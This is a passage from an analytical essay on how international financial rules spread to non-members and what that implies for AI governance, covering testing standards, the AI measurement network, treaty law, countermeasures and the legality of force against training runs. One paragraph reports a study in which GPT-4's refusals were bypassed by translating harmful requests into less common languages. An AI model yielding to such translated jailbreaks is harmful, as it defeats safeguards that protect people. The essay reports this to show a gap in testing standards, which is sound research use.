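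Investors' expectations can have a similar effect without government threats. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that lenders can't easily tell whether a foreign bank is sound, so they treat compliance with a recognised capital rule as a sign that it is. Once the main financial centres had adopted the rule, a bank from a country without it looked riskier. This explains why competition between countries led to stricter rules instead of a race to the bottom.

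The evidence for market pressure is good but incomplete. Ho (2002), in *Compliance and International Soft Law*, studied 107 countries and found that market forces only partly explained which countries complied. Ho also found that democracies were consistently more likely to implement the rule, while countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to. The finding about banking crises fits poorly with the theory that governments adopted the rule after learning from their own mistakes.

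The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank encouraged every country to adopt the 1988 rule, and one study found that dealings with the IMF help explain which countries did. Their advice on the more complex Basel II was inconsistent. The IMF told Belize not to adopt it but urged French-speaking West Africa to do so. Their published assessments put limited pressure on governments because taking part was voluntary. *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter, 2004) reports that 91 of the IMF's 184 members had completed at least one assessment by May 2003. China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had taken no part.

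Regulators also imitate one another. Bank supervisors meet in regional networks and compare how they apply the standards. An official who has followed respected neighbours is easier to defend if a bank later fails.

Jones and Zeitz tried to separate these channels using data on countries outside the committee, 96 of them in 2008 and 65 in 2013. They divided Basel II into ten parts and counted how many each country had adopted. They tested whether a country adopted more parts when the countries it was connected to had adopted more on average, controlling for IMF programmes and other factors. The table shows how many more parts a country adopted for each additional part its connections had adopted on average.

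| Connected countries | 2008 | 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those where its own banks operate | 0.57 | No clear effect |
| Those in the same networks of supervisors | 1.09 | No clear effect |
| Those with the same credit rating, which compete for the same investors | No clear effect | 0.28 |
| Those whose banks operate in it | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Its main trading partners | No clear effect | No clear effect |

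A country's trade links made no clear difference to adoption. The results changed between the two years partly because countries with banks abroad, such as China and Brazil, joined the committee and were no longer counted as outsiders. The smaller economies that remained seem to have cared more about attracting investors.

The evidence that supervisors imitate one another held up better than the evidence for an effect of banks abroad when Jones and Zeitz tried other statistical models. But imitation is still hard to distinguish from similar countries joining the same networks and making similar choices. The data also don't include banks' plans to expand, so they can't show whether regulators adopted the rules to get their banks into new markets. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases are better evidence of that motive.

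### Rules adopted on paper

Basel II let large banks use their own models to calculate risk, and its complexity limited how much of it non-members adopted. In a survey of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee, 71 had adopted at least one of its ten parts by 2015, but the average was only 3.5 parts. For Basel III, the stricter standard that followed the financial crisis, the average was 1.3 parts out of eight. Jones and Zeitz note that even these figures may be too high, because regulators applying the standards were probably more likely to respond to the survey.

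A country can also adopt a rule in full and then not enforce it. In a World Bank survey that Walter cites, 90% of countries had formally adopted the 8% rule. Indonesian banks reported average capital of 19.3% in early 2002, compared with 12.4% for American banks. Yet the rating agency Moody's gave them an average grade of E for financial strength, the lowest on its scale, and gave American banks a B. The Indonesian banks may not have been cheating. The government had rescued many of them with its own bonds, which the rule could count as free of risk, so a bank could meet the standard and still be weak.

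Walter predicts that governments will pretend to comply when a standard is costly to follow and outsiders can't easily check. His comparison of ten East Asian economies fits this prediction. Eight met the IMF's standard for publishing economic data, which is cheap to follow and simple to verify. None had fully adopted international accounting standards, which cost more to follow and are harder to verify.

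### Public lists of countries that fall short

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies much more on pressure. A country with lax rules can attract dirty money that other countries turn away, so it may gain by not adopting their standards. The FATF has about 40 members, but it and its regional partner bodies evaluate around 200 jurisdictions. It puts those with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list".

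The Financial Action Task Force began listing uncooperative jurisdictions in 2000 and named 23 within two years. By October 2006, all of them had made enough changes to be removed from that list. The present lists work largely through private banks, which make more checks on customers from a listed country or stop serving them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to developing and emerging economies by 7.6% of GDP on average. The cost to the country is much smaller than 7.6% of GDP because inflows aren't income, but it is still large enough to concern finance ministers.

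Pakistan, which isn't a member, shows how much a country may do to get off the grey list. It was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions. During that time, its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. Pakistan also needed IMF loans, so the list was not the only pressure on it.

Jones and Zeitz describe the FATF's standards as the exception among financial rules, since there is little evidence that pressure from powerful states spread the others. The pressure seems to have changed how firms behave as well as the law. In an experiment published as *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. Firms in tax havens were more likely to demand proper identification than firms in rich countries such as the United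 States. The havens had faced years of outside pressure, while the United States had helped write the rules and faced much less.

The FATF's lists have failed against governments that were already isolated. North Korea and Iran have spent many years on the black list or its predecessors without meeting the FATF's demands. Powerful states can also avoid being listed, because the FATF decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not put Russia on either list by late 2025, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

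### Which AI rules would spread

Simmons asks whether a non-member state gains by copying a rule, and Walter asks whether others can tell if the state has really done so. The table applies both questions to AI.

| AI rule | What an outsider gains by copying it | How easily others can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing models before release | Sales to customers who ask for the results | Fairly easily, if others can repeat the tests |
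| Publishing a safety framework | A better reputation at little cost | They can see the document but not whether the developer follows it |
| Reporting incidents | Warnings from others, if they share theirs in return | With difficulty, since a developer can stay silent |
| Limiting training runs | Less than it could gain by continuing | With great difficulty, unless it admits inspectors |

Access to a large market should help spread the first three. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. But a capital rule applies to a whole bank, while a developer could test the model it sells in Europe and keep a more dangerous one for use at home. A club that wants to influence how a foreign company works should make access depend on the company's safeguards for all its advanced models, including those it hasn't released.

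Customers and investors would probably put less pressure on AI developers than they put on banks. A bank's lenders lose money if it fails, so they have their own reason to check that it holds enough capital. A company that buys an AI model wants it to be accurate and reliable, but if someone used the model to design a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people. Market demand may therefore spread tests of reliability long before tests for catastrophic risks.

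A ban on training is much harder to spread because each country that adopts it makes defying it more profitable for the others. Suppose developers in four countries split a $100 billion market equally. If three countries stop their developers from training better models, the fourth country's developers could eventually take most of the other $75 billion. Simmons gives the example of economic sanctions, where a country that ignores them can charge the sanctioned country higher prices. In such cases she expects rules to spread only under political pressure.

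An AI club could apply that pressure with a list like the FATF's. If it named countries that refused inspections, chip sellers would check orders from them more carefully and banks might hesitate to finance their data centres. Like trade penalties, this could work on smaller states but not on the United States or China. A halt would also need a faster process than the FATF's, whose full evaluations take well over a year, to bring in nearly every country in time. The club should list any country that turns inspectors away immediately, without waiting for a full review of its laws.

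### The network of AI institutes

The closest AI equivalent of the Basel Committee is a network of government institutes that test advanced models. It was founded in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The head of South Korea's institute said the network changed its name because it needed to realign its priorities as AI advanced (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*).

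In February 2026 the network's members listed eight points they agreed on, such as setting clear objectives for each test and reporting methods openly enough for others to repeat it. They had not settled how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities or how to test whole AI systems rather than models, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network this year.

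The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises independent testers on choosing existing tests, getting a model's best performance and checking automatic grading against human judgement. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out difficult tasks, which are among the most useful tests for catastrophic risks. The network will pay particular attention to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

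This is far from the network that Scholefield and colleagues propose, which could pause dangerous development. The members also have national aims. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The guidance is also meant to help businesses and governments outside the network, but no non-member government is known to have adopted it. Australia's industry department published it within weeks, but Australia is a member and helped write it. Five months is too short to judge whether the guidance will spread, since the 1988 capital rule took about four years to reach many non-members. The capital rule spread partly because members made access to their markets depend on following it, and no member yet does this for the guidance.

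Outsiders may also have a choice of standards. On 16 July, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). It isn't yet clear whether the organization will write testing standards. If it does, and they are looser than the small group's, a developer could cite them to show that it follows an international standard. Banks had no such alternative in 1988, when the United States and Britain dominated international finance and had already agreed on a common approach.

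Joint testing could reduce this risk at little expense. The Basel Committee included supervisors from non-member countries in its work in the 1990s, and supervisors from 140 countries endorsed a 1996 report on cross-border banking that some of them had helped to write. The AI network could likewise invite testers from China and from India, which has its own AI safety institute but isn't a member, to run the same tests on the same models and compare results. Those countries would then have people who knew the methods and had helped to improve them, even if their governments never joined.

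## What a club may lawfully do to states outside it

A government that copies a club's testing standard can drop it whenever it likes. A club that fears a dangerous training run abroad may want to impose its rules on governments that never accepted them, but international law makes that difficult. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state (one that isn't a party) without that state's consent.

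### What counts as consent

The convention makes duties much harder to create than rights. A third state takes on a duty only if the parties meant the treaty to create it and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Neither silence nor years of voluntary compliance is enough. Changing the duty later normally requires the consent of both the parties and that state.

When a treaty gives a right to a state outside it, the law presumes that the state agrees unless it indicates otherwise, but a state that uses the right has to meet the treaty's conditions. An AI treaty could make use of this rule. If the MIRI draft gave non-parties a right to rent chips in members' data centres, a state that rented them would have to accept the treaty's monitoring there without joining. The monitoring would not cover chips the state owned at home.

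Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state joined because of a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. The 1969 conference that adopted the convention decided not to extend this rule to economic pressure, which it condemned only in a separate declaration. A club can therefore use an embargo to push a country into a binding treaty, but if it threatens to bomb the country's data centres, the treaty might be void.

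### When a treaty rule becomes custom

A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law, meaning a general practice that states accept as legally required. A customary rule binds every state except those that persistently objected while it was forming.

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. West Germany had signed but not ratified a 1958 convention on the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that it still had to follow the convention's method for drawing boundaries. The court accepted that a treaty rule can become customary law, even quickly. Very widespread and representative participation in the treaty might be enough, as long as it included the states whose interests were "specially affected".

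But Denmark and the Netherlands lost. Too few states had ratified the convention, and the convention let states opt out of its boundary rule through reservations. The two countries cited about fifteen cases of governments using the rule, but more than half the states involved were or soon became parties, so they were presumably just applying the convention. Nothing showed that the others had felt legally obliged to use the rule.

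The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, explains that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power, so the United States and China could not make law for everyone merely because only they have frontier capability. For a rule on foreign investment, the phrase would cover both the countries that invest and those that receive the money. By the same logic, a rule on frontier AI would have to take account of the countries the technology endangers as well as those that build it. The commission does accept that a few states' practice can be enough to establish a rule if the inaction of the rest shows that they accept it as law.

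That would be hard to show for a halt. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* give little weight to what parties do to obey their treaty, and more to what non-parties do. A state's silence counts only if it knew of the practice, had time to respond and had a reason to. A country that trains no frontier models because it has no large data centre isn't following a rule. The best evidence would be a non-party that could train frontier models but stopped and said the law required it to. However, a non-party that wanted to continue could object from the start and remain exempt.

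Drafters can make it a little more likely that a treaty's rule becomes customary law. A general ban on building superintelligence is a more plausible customary rule than a limit of 10^24 FLOP that a technical body can change. Forbidding reservations would help too.

An older customary duty may be more useful in the short term. States must take care that activities under their control do not cause serious harm to other countries. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice applied this duty to countries outside the climate treaties. If such a country doesn't cooperate as the treaty members do, it carries the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate. A club could argue the same about AI. However, the opinion concerned the environment, and the duty requires care rather than a halt, so a developer that tested and secured its models could claim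 to have met it.

### Treaties said to bind everyone

Some lawyers argue that certain treaties create "objective regimes", which bind all states because they settle the status of a place or govern a matter of general interest. *Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif* reports that this is the usual view of the Antarctic Treaty. *Environmental Protection in Antarctica* (Akerib, 2021), a student paper that draws on the main legal authorities, rejects this view for the treaty's 1991 environmental protocol, because the parties would have to intend to regulate outsiders and outsiders would have to accept the regime, and neither has happened. In 2020 the protocol had 41 parties, less than a quarter of the UN's membership, and they had no reliable way to apply it to other countries' ships and citizens.

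The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the French article redefines an objective treaty as one whose parties use lawful means to persuade outsiders not to undermine it. An outsider that resisted this pressure would still break no rule.

Control of the route to Antarctica offers more leverage. The main ports of departure are all in five countries that are parties to the protocol: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Chile and New Zealand. These countries could check foreign ships before letting them leave, but Akerib found that only New Zealand had explicitly written this into its Antarctic law. Even New Zealand decided it couldn't prosecute the crew of a German yacht that sailed without the required environmental assessment, because they had left the country. Germany was able to act because it was also a party. Chip suppliers are in a similar position with AI, since they have much more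 power before delivery than afterwards.

In 1964 the International Law Commission debated an article on objective regimes. One member warned that states might see it as approving world government by the great powers, which had used such regimes to impose conditions on small states. The commission left the article out. A halt run by Washington and Beijing would invite the same objection. The legal claim would also be weaker than in Antarctica, where no country's sovereignty is generally recognised, because data centres stand on countries' own territory.

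### Agreeing in advance to follow a club

A universal treaty can require its parties to follow rules made by a smaller group. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which has more than 90 parties, does this for fish that cross or straddle national waters. Regional organisations set the catch limits, and a party may fish a regulated stock only if it joins the relevant organisation or agrees to apply its rules. The organisation's inspectors may board the ships of any party to the agreement, whether or not it has joined the organisation.

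In return, countries with a real interest in the fishery have a right to join the organisation that regulates it. In an AI version, all parties could promise to respect a training limit set by a small club, and each would have the right to join that club on published conditions. Without that right, governments would be promising to obey a body that could exclude them for ever. The fishing agreement still can't bind a state that joins neither it nor the regulating organisation, although members can close their ports to that state's ships.

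States that join the UN give a broader form of advance consent, because they agree to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. In 2004 the Council used this power in Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council's fifteen members thus made law for all 191 UN members, including some that had refused to join the weapons treaties. Pakistan, then on the Council, questioned the Council's right to legislate in this way but voted in favour.

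A similar resolution could require every state to prevent its companies from carrying out large training runs. It would have to go beyond Resolution 1540 to cover governments' own programmes. It would also need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The United States and China could promise in their treaty not to veto it. Britain, France and Russia also have vetoes, which is a good reason to bring them into a halt early, whatever their AI capability.

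### Pressure that needs no justification, and pressure that does

A state may take any unfriendly measure that breaks no obligation. Lawyers call this retorsion. Club members can refuse to sell chips, deny visas, withdraw aid or cut off access to their models without showing that the outsider has done anything wrong.

The members' other treaties, including WTO rules on trade, set the limits on what a club may do to outside states. Where a member and an outsider both belong to an earlier treaty, that treaty still governs relations between them. A member that had promised an outsider access to computing power couldn't use the club's ban to excuse breaking that promise.

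Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal but become lawful as a response to another state's breach. Examples might include suspending an aviation treaty or freezing a central bank's reserves. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply and must offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate and must not involve force.

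A non-party does not break any promise to the club by starting a training run. To use countermeasures, members would have to argue that the run breached the customary duty to prevent harm. They might also have to show that it injured them in particular, because the 2001 articles on state responsibility leave open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although most of them had not been attacked. The freeze supports the case for a wider right, but it is a weaker precedent for acting against a training run because Russia's breach was obvious.

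The MIRI draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans together as steps to try before force, but they differ a good deal legally. For example, nobody has a right to a visa, while a foreign government's property usually has immunity.

A state that leaves the treaty is easier to act against. It remains bound during its notice period, and if it breached the treaty in that time by refusing to give up its large chip clusters, the members could still take countermeasures after it left. The draft goes further and keeps former members exposed to the same forcible measures as any other outsider. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions and did not authorise force.

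Seizing chips on their way to an outsider would also be difficult. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the ship *So San* and found North Korean missiles bound for Yemen. The United States let the delivery go ahead because no law prohibited Yemen from buying them. Members can search cargo in their own ports and on ships under their own flags, but to search a ship flying another state's flag on the high seas, they would generally need that state's consent.

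### Force under the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state, whether or not it has joined the treaty, is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The member taking action must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, take no territory, and stop once the threat is gone. MIRI's *Summary* adds that other members must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against non-signatories.

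Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. This may work between members, since a state can consent to what others do on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows the union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. (How far a state can consent to force in advance is disputed.)

The outsider has not consented to the club's terms. Its right not to be attacked comes from the UN Charter, which the club's members have also joined, and some parties to a treaty can't sign away the rights of the others. The outsider could defend itself and call on its allies. If it belonged to NATO, the United States would have promised both to help defend it and not to punish its attacker.

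Article XII has other legal problems:

- It applies to activities "in violation of" the treaty's limits, but a non-party can't violate limits that don't bind it.
- The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.
- A treaty is void if it conflicts with a rule that no agreement can override, and most lawyers think the ban on aggression is such a rule. The whole treaty would fall, not just the offending article.

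A court would probably avoid that last result by reading Article XII as allowing only what the Charter allows. The drafters could settle the matter by adding a sentence that says so.

### The dispute over striking first

The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. Its exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence could do enormous harm very quickly.

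Governments disagree about whether self-defence can begin before an attack. Many developing countries say it can't. The United States and Britain accept it when an attack is imminent, a standard that goes back to a British raid on an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. Kofi Annan, as UN secretary-general, took a similar view in 2005 but said states should bring more distant threats to the Security Council. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

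A defender of Article XII could reply that it may be impossible to stop a superintelligence once it exists, so the training run is the last chance to act. When judging whether a threat is imminent, some governments, including Britain's, consider whether they will have another chance to act.

This argument about timing is serious, but self-defence also requires an armed attack. A government that trains a model to help its economy isn't planning an attack, however reckless it is. If recklessness were enough, other countries could lawfully have bombed American and Chinese data centres before the treaty existed. The argument would be much stronger against a government that had threatened to use its AI as a weapon. Without such a threat, a strike on a country that had broken no rule would very probably be illegal.

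The draft's precedents don't fill this gap. The Security Council had ordered weapons inspections in Iraq before the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998. Iran had accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty before Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. Both countries had duties that the attackers could accuse them of breaking, and many governments still considered the attacks unlawful. No government has officially admitted to Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, so none has had to defend its legality.

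Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a state from taking action it thinks necessary for its security. They put the threat in writing because they expect clarity to strengthen deterrence. That may be right, since a government that expected human extinction would probably strike whether or not the law allowed it. But a country that joins under pressure could later cite the explicit threat to claim that its accession was void.

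### A lawful training run

Suppose a country that never joined the halt starts to train a model as capable as Grok 4. It has 100,000 H100s, enough to finish in about two months under MIRI's assumptions. No treaty forbids the run, and its government has not threatened anyone.

| What members might do | Legal ground | What remains contested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch by satellite and ask for an explanation | No rule forbids it | Spying inside the country |
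| Stop selling chips, cut off rented computing power, refuse visas | Retorsion | Whether trade law's security exception covers the export ban |
| Stop further chips on the way | Control of members' own ports and ships | Seizure at sea without the flag state's consent |
| Freeze the government's assets | Countermeasure, if the run breaches a duty | Whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI, and who may respond |
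| Ask the Security Council to order a halt | The Council's power over threats to peace | Whether a training run is such a threat, which the Council itself decides |
| Sabotage the run with a cyberattack | None, unless the Council authorises it or self-defence applies | Whether brief disruption without damage is illegal |
| Bomb the data centre | Council authorisation or self-defence | Whether self-defence can come first, and whether a run can count as an attack |

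The measures that members can lawfully take by themselves would probably not stop this run. Refusing to sell more chips would not affect the 100,000 already installed, and an asset freeze might take months to change the government's mind. Cutting off computing power would work at once if the country rented its chips from a member, but it owns them.

The Security Council could act in time, since it imposed sanctions on North Korea only five days after the 2006 nuclear test. But if the state outside the club were a permanent member, such as France, or had a close ally among the permanent members, a veto would leave the club with only measures that are slow or probably illegal.

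The club would have a much better legal position if it had obtained the country's consent when it sold the chips. American nuclear supply agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons let the United States demand its exports back if the buyer tests a bomb. Chip-supplying states could likewise require each buyer's government to agree in writing to accept inspections, observe a training limit, and return the chips if it broke the terms. A banned training run would then breach the agreement, and the supplier could respond with countermeasures without proving a new rule of customary international law. These terms would not legalise a strike. They also would not cover chips the country already owned, so suppliers should start attaching them before a halt is agreed.

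## Weighing and reducing the cost of excluding most states

A club has few lawful ways to force outsiders to do anything, so it depends on their voluntary cooperation. Founders who leave most states out save time in the negotiations, but those states may later be less willing to admit inspectors or share information.

### What exclusion costs

Inspectors need a government's permission to enter its territory, and a government that resents a treaty's terms can refuse. More than 140 countries have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives international nuclear inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, but Brazil has not. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any new duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wanted to protect its enrichment technology, so this complaint may be partly a pretext, but Brazil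 could make it because the treaty sets different rules for nuclear-armed states and everyone else.

A hidden project may also be in a country that only its own police can search. In 2003 American and British intelligence traced centrifuge parts bound for Libya to a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Malaysian police questioned the middlemen and published their findings in February 2004, which helped expose the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Malaysia cooperated without being a member, so excluding a country doesn't always deprive members of its help. But its police acted on a foreign tip, and a government with no stake in a halt has little reason to look for unregistered chips before anyone asks.

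States can also be slow to carry out duties they never negotiated. In Resolution 1540, the Security Council asked every state to report on its weapons laws within six months, and twelve years later 17 states had not filed a first report. Most probably lacked staff rather than goodwill. Negotiations would at least have shown earlier which ones needed help.

People exposed to a danger may notice things that the rule-makers miss. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 refused nearly all harmful requests in English but complied with 79% of them when the researchers could try each one in several less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but a testing standard written by a few rich countries could easily have the same gap.

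The clearest evidence on excluding states concerns access to benefits. In early 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization. It objected that foreign companies were using the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a system in which companies that use the samples promise the organization a share of their pandemic vaccines or other help. A country shut out of the benefits of AI could likewise stop reporting incidents or suspicious chip orders, and governments enforcing a halt could not spend four years negotiating a remedy.

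### Objections to a coalition of democracies

Ryan (2026), a former UN official, replied within days to Amodei's essay proposing a coalition of democracies. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that Amodei invokes the dangers of the nuclear age but overlooks its institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system included rivals as well as friends. A coalition of friends can't inspect the countries it trusts least, and it asks others to follow rules they had no part in writing. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences and would suffer badly from an AI-assisted attack.

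Ryan overstates the coalition's exclusivity by calling it a closed group, because Amodei would admit less aligned countries that meet its standards. The criticism about verification is sound for dangers such as engineered diseases, which cross borders no matter who causes them. It applies less to Amodei's other aim of keeping democracies ahead, which doesn't require China's permission. The nuclear precedent also supports both sides. Two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their joint draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pressed for a binding duty to negotiate on disarmament, and the next draft included one. A small group can therefore write the first draft of a treaty and still let other states change its terms.

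Ryan anticipates the objection that inspections may not work for biology and software. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected it in 2001. Ryan concludes that work on verification should start early. The same history suggests that an inspection system will fail if a major power refuses to accept it, even with wide participation.

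It is also hard to say which countries are democracies. Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* finds the logic of Amodei's coalition strong but raises the question of whether Türkiye and India would qualify. The United States faced this problem in 2021, when it invited about 110 governments to a Summit for Democracy. It invited Iraq, which the monitoring group Freedom House rated "not free", but not Singapore, which was rated "partly free". Pax Silica includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, so Washington has already given chips and money more weight than elections in choosing partners. Amodei's condition that members reject AI-powered repression is more workable than the label "democracy" because outsiders can examine what a government does with AI, although someone would still have to judge the evidence.

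*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would drop such tests altogether. It proposes a global organisation limited at first to preventing catastrophe, with no reference to human rights or constitutional values, so that governments with opposed ideologies could join. Companies would take part as well as states. This design suits a halt, for which China's participation matters more than agreement on free speech. The drawback is that the organisation could not object if a member used permitted AI to repress its own citizens.

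Yao Xu and Guo Borui, scholars at Fudan University in China, object to the coalition for other reasons. They argue that it ties technical standards to ideology and serves Anthropic's commercial interests. They also point out that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, which leaves people abroad unprotected. The objection about weapons raises a fair point about who gets a say, whatever Anthropic's motives.

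Official statements put more weight on development. When the General Assembly voted on a scientific panel in February 2026, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran asked that developing countries be heard. In July, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying in Shanghai, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

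China might stop supporting wide membership if it were offered a privileged seat. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it has a vote, it has led the opposition to admitting India. Developing countries that rely on China to argue for them should get their own seats written into any treaty before China signs.

### The case for starting small

The political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it. In his 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, Naím argued for bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change that number was about 20, since the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gases. Naím accepted that excluded countries would call this undemocratic, but he thought deadlock was worse. He also argued that any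 country willing to follow the founders' rules should be able to join later.

This method could give a number as low as two for AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A halt would need more than two states, though, because the states that supply the chips would also have to join.

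Naím's other evidence was that universal talks had produced no major agreement for over a decade. Universal talks have done better since. Governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015 and it took effect within a year, while the G20 never reached the trade deal Naím imagined for it. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reports that this ocean treaty went from 60 to 100 ratifications in about a year. But the UN had begun discussing the subject nearly two decades before governments adopted the text in 2023. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and Guterres was still calling for controls in July 2026. States can join a finished treaty quickly, so most of the delay comes from negotiating the text.

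Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. If humanity might not recover from that crisis, a few states have a strong reason to act first.

Defenders of a club can also argue that outsiders benefit from restraint they didn't negotiate. Children everywhere were exposed to less fallout after three governments stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. This is a good justification for the founders' limits on themselves, such as cancelling a training run in Texas, because those don't require other countries' permission. The argument is much weaker for a chip embargo on Kenya or a cap on its data centres, which would burden people who had no vote. A club owes outsiders more say the more it restricts them.

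### What the universal bodies produced in 2026

The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

| Body | Who takes part | Results by late 2026 |
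| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | A preliminary report in July |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | A first meeting in Geneva and a summary by its co-chairs |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | At least 37 signatory states, including China and Russia | A founding agreement |

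The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of harm is clear. The panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies, to avoid politicising its evidence. The panel may help a treaty most by giving governments a shared account of the danger, since they disagree about how much they would lose in a catastrophe.

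Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and its risks, the gaps between countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation. None of them limits frontier development. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

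China's organisation is open in principle. Zhao (2026), in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, reports Foreign Minister Wang Yi welcoming all parties. It had 29 original signatories, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Support for open-source AI could work against a halt, because nobody can recall published weights.

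Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. It finds more promise in technical work, such as the shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports that Costa Rica suggests developing by 2027. This work would be useful to a future treaty and can start without US approval.

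### A treaty written by the excluded

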